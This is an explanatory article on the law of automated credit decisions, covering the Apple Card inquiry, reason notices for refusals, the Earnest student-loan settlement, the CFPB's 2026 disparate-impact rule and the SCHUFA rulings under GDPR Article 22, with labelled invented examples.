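The department was more critical of how Goldman Sachs treated its customers. It concluded that the bank, under pressure to meet a launch date, "seemed unprepared" for its complex model to produce results that surprised people. The six-month wait made this worse, and the bank's quick change of policy showed that it could have reviewed credit terms sooner.

The bank's answers to the department are evidence against Hansson's suggestion that the algorithm was a "black box" whose results nobody could explain. The bank could apparently have given its customers the same answers all along. Still, it is easier to name the weak points in a woman's credit file than to show that they justify a limit one-twentieth of her husband's.

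Apple later added a web page that describes the data behind the decisions, including credit reports, utility payments and disposable income. In June 2020 the two companies also started Path to Apple Card, a programme in which they choose some refused applicants and invite them to complete steps such as paying down card debt or settling overdue balances. Those who complete the steps satisfactorily get the card. Few lenders tell refused applicants what to do and promise to approve them if they do it. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 of them, about 7 per cent, had been approved. Almost a third of applicants were on track for approval in the following weeks.

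### When a lender owes reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to send adverse action notices. A lender normally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. It must either include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains that the reasons must be accurate and specific, and must give the principal grounds for the decision. The lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low or that she failed to meet the bank's internal standards. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of credit history" is a sufficient reason, even if the lender doesn't say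 how long a history it required.

None of this helped Hansson's wife, because the bank had approved her. The law requires reasons for a refusal but not for the limit or interest rate on a new card. A refusal to raise an existing limit does count as adverse action, so the six-month wait may also have delayed when she could demand an explanation.

### Points lost on a scorecard

Even a simple model does not produce a list of reasons for a refusal. The invented applicant in the first section had an estimated 0.891 chance of repaying, just under her lender's cutoff of 0.90. She scored 2.1 points in the model and needed about 2.2. To write her notice, the lender has to work out where she lost points, which depends on whom it compares her with.

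Under the official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The averages below are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Her difference | Average, all applicants | Her difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +1.10 | −0.60 |
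| Share of credit limit in use | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Late payments | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Total, including the starting 3.0 | 2.10 | 2.20 | −0.10 | 3.25 | −1.15 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she lost points only for the share of her credit limit she was using. When she was compared with all applicants, her short credit history lost her the most points, followed by her late payment and then the share of her limit in use.

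The choice makes a practical difference to her. If the notice lists card use, she can pay down her balance and pass within weeks. If it lists credit history first, she may conclude that she can only wait, and she would need another year of history to pass the cutoff. Both notices would be accurate, and the commentary allows either.

### Reasons from a machine learning model

In a machine learning model, as in Fannie Mae's underwriting software, the effect of one fact can depend on the others. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists this dependence among the reasons such models can predict default better. But the dependence also makes it harder to say how much any single fact mattered.

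Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a second lender uses such a model and a cutoff of 90 per cent. Someone with a long credit history, light card use and no late payments gets an estimate of 98 per cent. A short history alone would lower this to 91, and heavy card use alone would lower it to 92. Together they lower it only to 90, because the model has learned that both are signs of much the same risk. A late payment lowers any of these estimates by 3 points. An applicant has all three problems, so her estimate is 87 per cent and the lender refuses her.

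The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is a common way to divide up the 11 missing points. It adds the problems one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the drop that each one causes. If the short history comes before the heavy card use, the history takes off 7 points and the card use takes off 1. In the opposite order, the card use takes off 6 and the history takes off 2. The averages are therefore 4.5 points for the history and 3.5 for the card use. The late payment takes off 3 points in any order.

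A different method starts from the refused application, fixes one problem at a time, and checks how far the estimate rises.

| Problem (invented) | Shapley value | Estimate if only this were fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4.5 points | 89% | Refused |
| Heavy card use | 3.5 points | 88% | Refused |
| Late payment | 3.0 points | 90% | Approved |

The late payment ranks last by Shapley value, but it is the only problem whose removal would change the decision. Fixing her card use does little because her short history still indicates the same risk.

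The lender could list all three factors here, but a real model may have hundreds. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so the ranking determines which ones the lender leaves out. If this lender named only the top two by Shapley value, it would omit the late payment. That would be particularly unfortunate if the payment was somebody else's and was in her file by mistake.

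Shapley values reasonably explain how the model got from 98 to 87 per cent, and a regulator looking for a suspicious factor might well prefer them. An applicant probably cares more about what would have got her approved. The commentary's two comparisons date from the era of scorecards, so they do not settle which method a lender should use for a model like this one. At a minimum, the lender should choose its method before it sees the results, or it could pick whichever one hides an embarrassing factor. It could also test its notices by changing the factors they name and checking whether the estimate improves.

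### Correcting the file

If a lender bases a refusal on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. The bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify.

The New York department cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which 5 per cent of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. A 2004 study by a consumer group found that 25 per cent of reports had errors that would lead to a refusal. The department also quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil, who described getting errors fixed as "slow to the point of tortuous".

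A correction changes only the data in the credit report. The applicant can ask the bureau to send the corrected report to lenders that received the old one in the past six months, but those lenders do not have to reopen her application.

| What the applicant wants | What US law guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| To learn the reason | The principal reasons for a refusal, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Each factor's weight, and the reasons for a low limit on a new card |
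| To correct the data | A copy of her credit report and an investigation of disputed entries, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act | The formula, and any conclusion drawn from accurate data |
| To get a new decision | No general right | She can reapply, and the lender can refuse her again |

### The case for a right to challenge a score

The missing right to a new decision is the main target of Citron and Pasquale's argument in *The Scored Society*. The US Constitution guarantees due process, which broadly means notice and a fair chance to be heard before the government deprives someone of something important. A private bank has no such duty. Citron and Pasquale argued that scoring systems should come with similar safeguards anyway, because a score can determine whether someone gets a home or a loan, and she often cannot find out how it came about. They wanted people to be able to challenge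 the way a score had classified them as well as the records behind it. (European data protection law goes further in this direction, as the SCHUFA cases show.)

People refused by one bank can try another, whereas nobody can switch to a different government. But trying another bank helps less when most lenders buy scores from the same few companies, because the applicant will have the same mistaken score at each bank. Cost is a more serious objection to hearings. Holding one for every refused credit card would be absurd, and lenders would pass the expense on to their customers.

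But review can be much cheaper than a hearing. Goldman Sachs opened its appeals to new cardholders within days of the first complaints, which suggests it did not expect them to cost too much. The department does not report how many people appealed or how often the bank changed its mind, so it is hard to tell how much the appeals helped them.

A new decision can also come from new data. In the months after the launch, Goldman Sachs gave some applicants with little or no credit history a "second look" based on their purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had registered with Apple. These applicants had little to lose, because the bank would otherwise have refused them. The bank limited those it approved to $2,500 of credit, and it ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its predictions more accurate.

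### What became of the 2022 and 2023 circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers Regulation B, twice explained how the duty to give reasons applies to AI. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are so complex that the reasons are hard to identify, so a bank could not defend a vague notice by saying that it didn't understand its own model.

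Many lenders copy a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) said that they could not just tick the closest item if it did not describe the actual reason. According to DSNews, this matters more with AI because some models use data harvested from consumer surveillance, so a lender may refuse someone for reasons that she would not think relevant to her finances. If a model marked an applicant down for the shops she used, "purchasing history" would probably have been too vague.

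The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covers 67 documents, including one from 2022 on how credit bureaus should investigate disputes. The bureau gave three reasons: it now wanted guidance only where that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it did not think anyone had relied on the documents enough to justify keeping them. It said much of its past guidance had gone beyond the law, but did not single out either circular on AI. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

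The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies. Other federal agencies and the states can enforce the law, and applicants can sue. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the rule applies to AI, and some have probably also noticed that the CFPB planned to do less enforcement. Applicants cannot easily make up for less guidance and enforcement themselves, because a notice with the wrong reason looks just like one with the right reason, and only someone with access to the model can tell them apart.

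It is unclear whether the bureau has changed course. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on the same subject on 5 May 2026. This may be a mix-up with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and message.

### The dispute over the OCC's framework

Bank examiners have access to the models. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from a recent executive order that uses the term for AI.

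Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. Its six parts are purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. A bank may classify a use of AI by what would happen if it failed, how much authority it has and how closely people supervise it, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple model that refuses mortgages could therefore rank as riskier than an advanced chatbot that summarises meetings. The framework also distinguishes between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

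These are suggestions to examiners. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on 23 November. Its main complaint, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), was that the OCC ignored the risk of AI models turning down creditworthy people without a clear reason and left banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, innovation and economic opportunity, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal could call its processes credible. His colleague Phillip Basil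 said the framework omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

The complaint about explanations is partly right. The framework lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider, and says that AI may make an outcome harder to explain but that a bank's legal obligations stay the same. A national bank that refuses people without accurate reasons is therefore still breaking the law. But reminding examiners of that duty is much weaker than having them sample refusals and check whether the reasons in the notices match what the model did.

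Basil's point about inconsistency also has some support. Examiners are told not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks do not have to define how much AI risk they will accept, yet the framework suggests that boards may define it. On responsibility, the same passage gives boards and senior managers an optional role. They may name accountable executives and receive information about important uses of AI.

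Better Markets (2026) had made a related argument in August, in a response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. It said that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires specific and accurate reasons, and that regulators should enforce this and reject the excuse that a model is too complex. It also objected that the banking agencies' new guidance on managing models, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use both. For now the exclusion probably matters little to someone refused by a conventional credit model, but it would matter more if banks let agents gather the evidence and decide on loans.

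A week before it attacked the framework, Better Markets called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. The audits would be new and could catch notices that give the wrong reasons. The guarantee would mostly repeat existing law, unless Congress also extended it to people like Hansson's wife, whom the bank approved with a credit limit that nobody could explain to her.

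## Earnest's student loan model: discrimination by effect and who tests for it

New York's regulator cleared Goldman Sachs of discrimination over the Apple Card after comparing outcomes for women and men with similar finances. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that, according to her office, had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denies breaking the law. Nine months later, the federal government stopped treating unintended disparities as a breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which left more of the enforcement to states and private plaintiffs.

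### What Massachusetts alleged

Earnest, founded in 2013, mainly makes and refinances private student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which Earnest signed to avoid a lawsuit, describes three automated stages in how the company assessed applications. In the first two, "knockout rules" could refuse an applicant who lacked a required attribute. In the third, a model produced a score used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing by signing, and no court tested the office's account of what went wrong.

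The refinancing model began as a scorecard. Staff chose its inputs and weights by hand, based on what they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The office alleged that this input was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms. It did not publish the size of the difference.

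Until June 2023, Earnest also used a knockout rule to refuse every non-citizen without a green card. It applied the rule before these people could submit a full application, so it never assessed whether they could repay. The office alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

Earnest's employees could also override the model. Company policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 individual underwriters made them, for both approvals and prices. They had a five-page list of factors, with no instructions on how to weigh them and no standard way to record decisions. An underwriter could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score corresponded to a higher rate. One such adjustment could move an application across the cutoff, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.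 In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases.

These judgments may have continued to affect lending after underwriters lost the freedom to make them. The office alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, which it began offering in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained this way learns whom the company used to approve rather than who repays. If underwriters had favoured law-firm employees for no good reason, the new model could have repeated that mistake for every applicant.

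Earnest's own rules required its compliance officer to receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met its fair lending policy. According to the office, the officer never received any such confirmation.

### What Earnest agreed to change

The attorney general decides how to use the $2.5 million, and the settlement reserves none of it for people Earnest refused. Earnest's other duties under the settlement closely match the allegations.

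| Allegation | What Earnest must do |
|---|---|
| College default rates put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage | Keep both college default rates and school rankings out of its models |
| A knockout rule refused non-citizens without green cards | End the rule and not recreate it in a later model |
| Staff overrode the model without clear standards | Train underwriters, control overrides, review decisions yearly and keep records for four years |
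| Nobody tested for disparate impact | Test models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update |
| Some refusal notices gave the wrong reasons | Use interpretable models and be able to check each reason on each notice |

Earnest must also appoint a team to oversee its algorithms and let employees report suspected bias without repercussions. For each application, it must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and any price offered. For each loan, it must also keep a record of whether the borrower later fell behind. These records could let someone check years later whether a different model would have done better. After an initial compliance report, the company must report to the attorney general annually for three years.

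The settlement sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be. It also does not specify what Earnest must do if it finds another model that predicts default just as well with a smaller gap. Earnest must modify its models to comply with fair lending law, so both issues depend on what that law requires.

### How a model without race can produce a gap

Suppose two graduates have the same salary, the same debts and no missed payments. The default rate among former students is 3 per cent at the first graduate's college and 12 per cent at the second's. If a scorecard deducts two points for each percentage point of that rate, the second graduate starts 18 points behind because other people failed to repay their loans. If Black students are more likely than White students to attend high-default colleges, a larger share of them will lose those points, even though the model has no information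 about race.

A lender could reply that the college's record helps predict default, perhaps because it is related to future earnings. That is more plausible for an 18-year-old than for someone refinancing, who often has a salary and a repayment history of her own. Once a model includes those, the college average may add little to its accuracy. Earnest would have needed to test the model with and without the average to find out.

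*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) sets out the three steps lawyers usually follow to examine such a case. The person suing first shows that a neutral practice leads to worse outcomes for a protected group. The lender can then justify the practice with a business need. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

### Searching for a model with a smaller gap

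A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications each from groups A and B. Its current model uses college default rates and approves 720 people from A and 480 from B. Dividing the lower approval rate by the higher one gives 48% / 72%, or 0.67. In employment cases, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

The lender's analysts then train many other models on the same past loans and keep two.

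| Model (invented) | Approved from A | Approved from B | Ratio | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, with college default rates | 720 | 480 | 0.67 | 90 |
| Second, with more detail on each person's own payments | 660 | 540 | 0.82 | 90 |
| Third, with the smallest gap | 630 | 570 | 0.90 | 95 |

All three models approve 1,200 people. The second has as many defaults as the first, so the lender loses nothing by switching to it, at least if the loans are of similar size. The third has five more defaults. If a default again costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, switching to the third model reduces the lender's profit from 1,110 − 810 = 300 units to 1,105 − 855 = 250. It is much harder to say whether a model that earns a sixth less still serves the lender's needs "equally well".

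Alternatives like the second model exist because models can be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that two such models can make opposite predictions about the same person. If the lender switched models, it would therefore refuse some applicants from group A whom it now approves. They may reasonably feel aggrieved, but so may the people from group B whom the current model refuses, and neither model is obviously the neutral starting point.

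Some evidence also comes from real loan applications. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. None of the basic models used sensitive traits such as ethnicity. He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random borrower who defaulted.

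| Model | AUC | Approval ratio for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model trained to reduce the gap | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network was more accurate than the logistic model but had a wider gap. The last model was less accurate than the neural network but beat the logistic model on both measures, so a lender still using the logistic model could have improved both its predictions and its ratio by switching. Another method, which changed how much each past application counted in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 0.011. These results come from one lender, and both methods require data on which group past applicants belonged to. An American lender that used race in this way, even if only in training, might face a claim of intentional discrimination.

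*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough. This addresses some people's doubt that a duty to search could ever end, since a lender can always train another model. Stopping can be reasonable because, if a lender generates models at random by the same method, each new one is less likely to improve on the best so far. The chance that the next model has a smaller gap than all n before it is 1 / (n + 1), or 1 in 100 after 99 models. A better method might still find a smaller gap, and the lender should check the chosen model on fresh applications, because the smallest gap out of a hundred is probably small partly by luck.

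A refused applicant can't run this search because she has neither the lender's data nor its model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the third step of the legal test has rarely mattered because plaintiffs could not find alternatives and lenders had little reason to look. It proposes a duty for lenders to make reasonable efforts to search. Lenders have the data to do this, but no federal law clearly requires it, and in 2026 the main federal credit regulator rejected the legal theory behind the proposed duty.

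### The bureau's new reading of the law

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that statement in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. In the bureau's view, a neutral criterion now breaches the Act only if it stands in for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people because of that trait.

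The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases this mainly on the wording of the statute. The Act forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's mindset, and when this fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a consequence. The credit act has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the 1977 rule, had relied only on congressional committee reports.

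The National Consumer Law Center, which represents borrowers' interests, thinks it implausible that everyone misread the Act for half a century. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) cites a 1994 statement in which the Justice Department, the housing department and the banking regulators accepted disparate impact claims. Congress amended the Act several times without ending such claims. The Senate committee also wrote in 1976 that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, as a guide.

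The agencies have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact, as the critics claim, but the courts have given that reading less support. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts assumed it was correct without deciding the question, and two others accepted it with little analysis. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the latter two judgments on other grounds and has never decided the issue itself.

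The bureau's argument from wording also has a weak point. Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, forbids businesses to "discriminate" because of race and, like the credit act, has no phrase about consequences. The Supreme Court still held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that the Court explained this only briefly, and that the same section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit act has no similar exemption. The distinction is fair, but it means the missing phrase alone does not settle the question.

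Another disagreement is about what the test makes lenders do. The bureau fears that a lender will consider race when it designs its policies, so as to avoid being sued, and that this may violate the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In the invented example, the lender does choose the second model because of its results for group B. Opponents of the rule answered that the bureau gave no examples of lenders balancing their results by race. They added that credit is unlike university admissions because one person's loan need not cost another person hers. (The invented example fixes the total at 1,200 approvals, but a lender with a better model could approve more.)

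Intent is hard to prove in automated lending. A trained model has no motives, so a plaintiff would have to show that the people who built it intended to discriminate. Earnest's staff at least chose their scorecard's inputs by hand and may have recorded their reasons. If software picks from thousands of inputs, a plaintiff may find no such decision to examine. The bureau answers that disparate impact claims could burden AI developers and hold back models that would extend credit to more people. It adds that if the Act leaves some harm uncovered, that was Congress's choice.

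### What remains illegal

No court has yet ruled on whether the new rule is valid. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins, and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

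People can still sue lenders for disparate impact under the credit act itself. The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they can reject the bureau's new view, as they could have rejected its old one.

| Type of claim | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination in any loan, including through a deliberate proxy | Still illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
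| Disparate impact in mortgages and other home loans | Still covered by the Fair Housing Act, under the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling |
| Disparate impact in student loans, car loans and credit cards | The bureau no longer recognises it; courts could disagree, and some state laws cover it |

The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but it cannot undo the Supreme Court's ruling that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. That ruling is relevant to racial gaps in mortgage refusals, but it does not help most student borrowers because their loans are not for housing.

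The Earnest case shows how a state can fill this gap. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of college default rates violated the federal credit act and therefore also Chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law. The bureau's new reading weakens that argument. But the state also alleged that the practice was unfair and deceptive under Chapter 93A independently of the federal act, and it relied only on state law for its complaints about overrides and the lack of testing. A similar case today could proceed on those grounds. But Earnest settled, and no judge has decided whether failing to test a model is an unfair practice.

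Other states have signalled they will act. New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders on the day the federal rule appeared, reminding them that disparate impact may be illegal under state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May.

### Who tests now

After the Earnest settlement, the law firm FBT Gibbons advised lenders to keep testing and to have clear written policies for exceptions to a model's decisions. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns lenders that operate in several states not to treat the federal rule as permission to stop monitoring. A lender that uses one model nationwide has good reason to follow this advice because the model has to satisfy the strictest state, but a lender that operates only where state law is weak has less reason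 to do so.

Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so those that want to test for discrimination estimate race instead, for example from surnames and addresses. Industry groups asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could keep doing this to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but it did not forbid the practice.

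Different tests of the same lender can also give different results. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, compared the returns on loans to different groups. If a lender charges one group too much for its risk, loans to that group should be unusually profitable. The audited lender's loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than its loans to other racial groups, and its loans to men were less profitable than its loans to women. By this measure, the lender was not overcharging Black borrowers, but it may have been overcharging women relative to men. The test covers only people who got loans, so a lender could pass it and still have an approval ratio of 0.67.

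Outside testers also have a financial stake in the dispute. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that two plaintiffs in the Washington case are fair-lending compliance firms, which stand to lose business if lenders no longer fear these claims. That doesn't make their legal argument wrong, and they know better than most how often tests find a problem a lender can fix.

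If a lender stops testing, its applicants are unlikely to notice. Massachusetts used its investigative power to learn how Earnest made its decisions, and the settlement lets it request the raw data on the state's consumers. According to NCLC, Mississippi is the only state with no credit discrimination statute of its own. An applicant there who suspects a lender scored her lower because of her college would have to persuade a federal court that the credit act still covers unintended effects, then get the lender's data to prove them.

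## SCHUFA: when a credit score counts as a decision

A refused borrower in the European Union can sometimes demand that a person make a new decision, a right US law does not generally give. It comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores and its customers chose whom to do business with. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a score is itself a decision if the lender relies on it strongly enough. Credit scoring continued in Germany, where a new law has expressly permitted it since 20 November 2026, but agencies and lenders now have more obligations to the people they score.

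### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU reads the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains, which helps applicants who never learn that software turned them down.

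| Exception to the prohibition | Possible example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company | An online lender decides on an instant loan | The company must offer human intervention, let the person state her view and let her contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | A statute permits credit scoring | The statute must contain suitable safeguards |
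| The person explicitly consents | An applicant agrees to an automated credit check | The same as for a contract |

The CJEU held that suitable safeguards under the second exception include at least the same three rights. The company must also use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

Article 15 of the GDPR separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. A company that can show it made no such decision therefore avoids the prohibition, the safeguards and the duty to explain.

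### One company scores and another refuses

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman identified as OQ did not get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA described its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted.

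OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the state where SCHUFA has its headquarters. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether creating a score could fall under Article 22.

The CJEU split the article into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says the word may include a "measure". The judges considered the term broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.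 They concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it creates a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

In ordinary language, SCHUFA had made a prediction and the bank had made a decision. The judges stretched the word "decision" to cover SCHUFA's score, partly because they saw a gap in the law. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, OQ could not have required SCHUFA to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

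The gap would have been smaller if the bank's software had refused everyone below a cutoff, because Article 22 would then have covered the bank's own decision. OQ could have demanded human intervention from the bank, though still not a proper explanation of the score. But if a bank employee had looked at each file and almost always followed the score, the bank could have argued that its decision was not solely automated. Neither company would then have owed OQ anything under a narrow reading of Article 22. This is the best argument for the ruling, since otherwise a bank could avoid Article 22 by buying the score from another company and having an employee approve the result.

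### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

The CJEU gave no percentage for "strongly". Genicot points out that the same score could count as a decision when one lender uses it but not when another does. The agency also has to give people some information before it processes their data, even though it may not yet know who will buy the score or how they will use it.

Four lenders might receive scores from the same agency. Comparing each lender's decisions on applicants just below 90 per cent and otherwise similar applicants just above it would show how much that lender relies on the scores.

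| Lender (invented) | Refused just below 90 per cent | Refused just above 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 90 | 100% | 20% |
| An employee reviews everyone below 90 | 95% | 20% |
| The score is one of many factors | 26% | 24% |
| The lender accepts only people with very high incomes | 95% | 94% |

The score clearly determines the outcome at the first lender and has little influence at the third. At the second, an employee reads every low-scoring file, but a low score nearly always leads to refusal. Under the CJEU's reasoning, her review probably doesn't take the score outside Article 22, because the judges asked whether the agency's scoring was automated and how strongly the lender relied on it. The fourth lender refuses as many low-scoring applicants as the second, but it would have refused nearly all of them even without the score. A court that counted only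 refusals below the cutoff would wrongly treat these two lenders alike.

An applicant cannot make this comparison, because she sees only her own refusal. In a July 2025 order, Munich's higher regional court took the view that a claimant could not stop SCHUFA-style automated scoring without showing that a decision rested decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

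On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, made it easier to show that a credit score was decisive. People who want an explanation must still prove this, Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, but at first they need only show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was the reason. This seems fair, because the companies have the evidence that could rebut the presumption. It is less clear how the rule would help someone who got a loan at a higher interest rate and doesn't know what she would have paid with a better score.

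The ruling concerned four people who had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. According to Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026), SCHUFA had already sent them tables with their scores, rating levels, estimated chances of meeting their obligations, and the types of data it had used, with the default risk for each. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. The Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside at least in part, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the Dresden court must hear all four cases again.

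SCHUFA does not have to explain every score it creates, so Nicolas's headline is partly right to call this a decision in favour of the data collectors. But the judges also held that, where someone does have a right to an explanation, letters like those SCHUFA sent in 2023 are not enough. They left the Dresden court to decide how much detail is necessary.

### Who can review a score

The CJEU's ruling makes SCHUFA responsible for the score, but human intervention at a credit agency seems unlikely to achieve much. An employee there can check that the data belong to the right person, remove a debt that someone else owes and recalculate the score, but she cannot grant the loan.

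A reviewer at the agency also has little room for judgement. The invented applicant with a 0.891 chance of repaying did pay late, during a week in hospital, so the reviewer would find nothing to correct. If she raised the score out of sympathy, it would no longer be a statistical estimate, and lenders would have less reason to trust it. Only the bank could excuse the late payment and approve the loan anyway.

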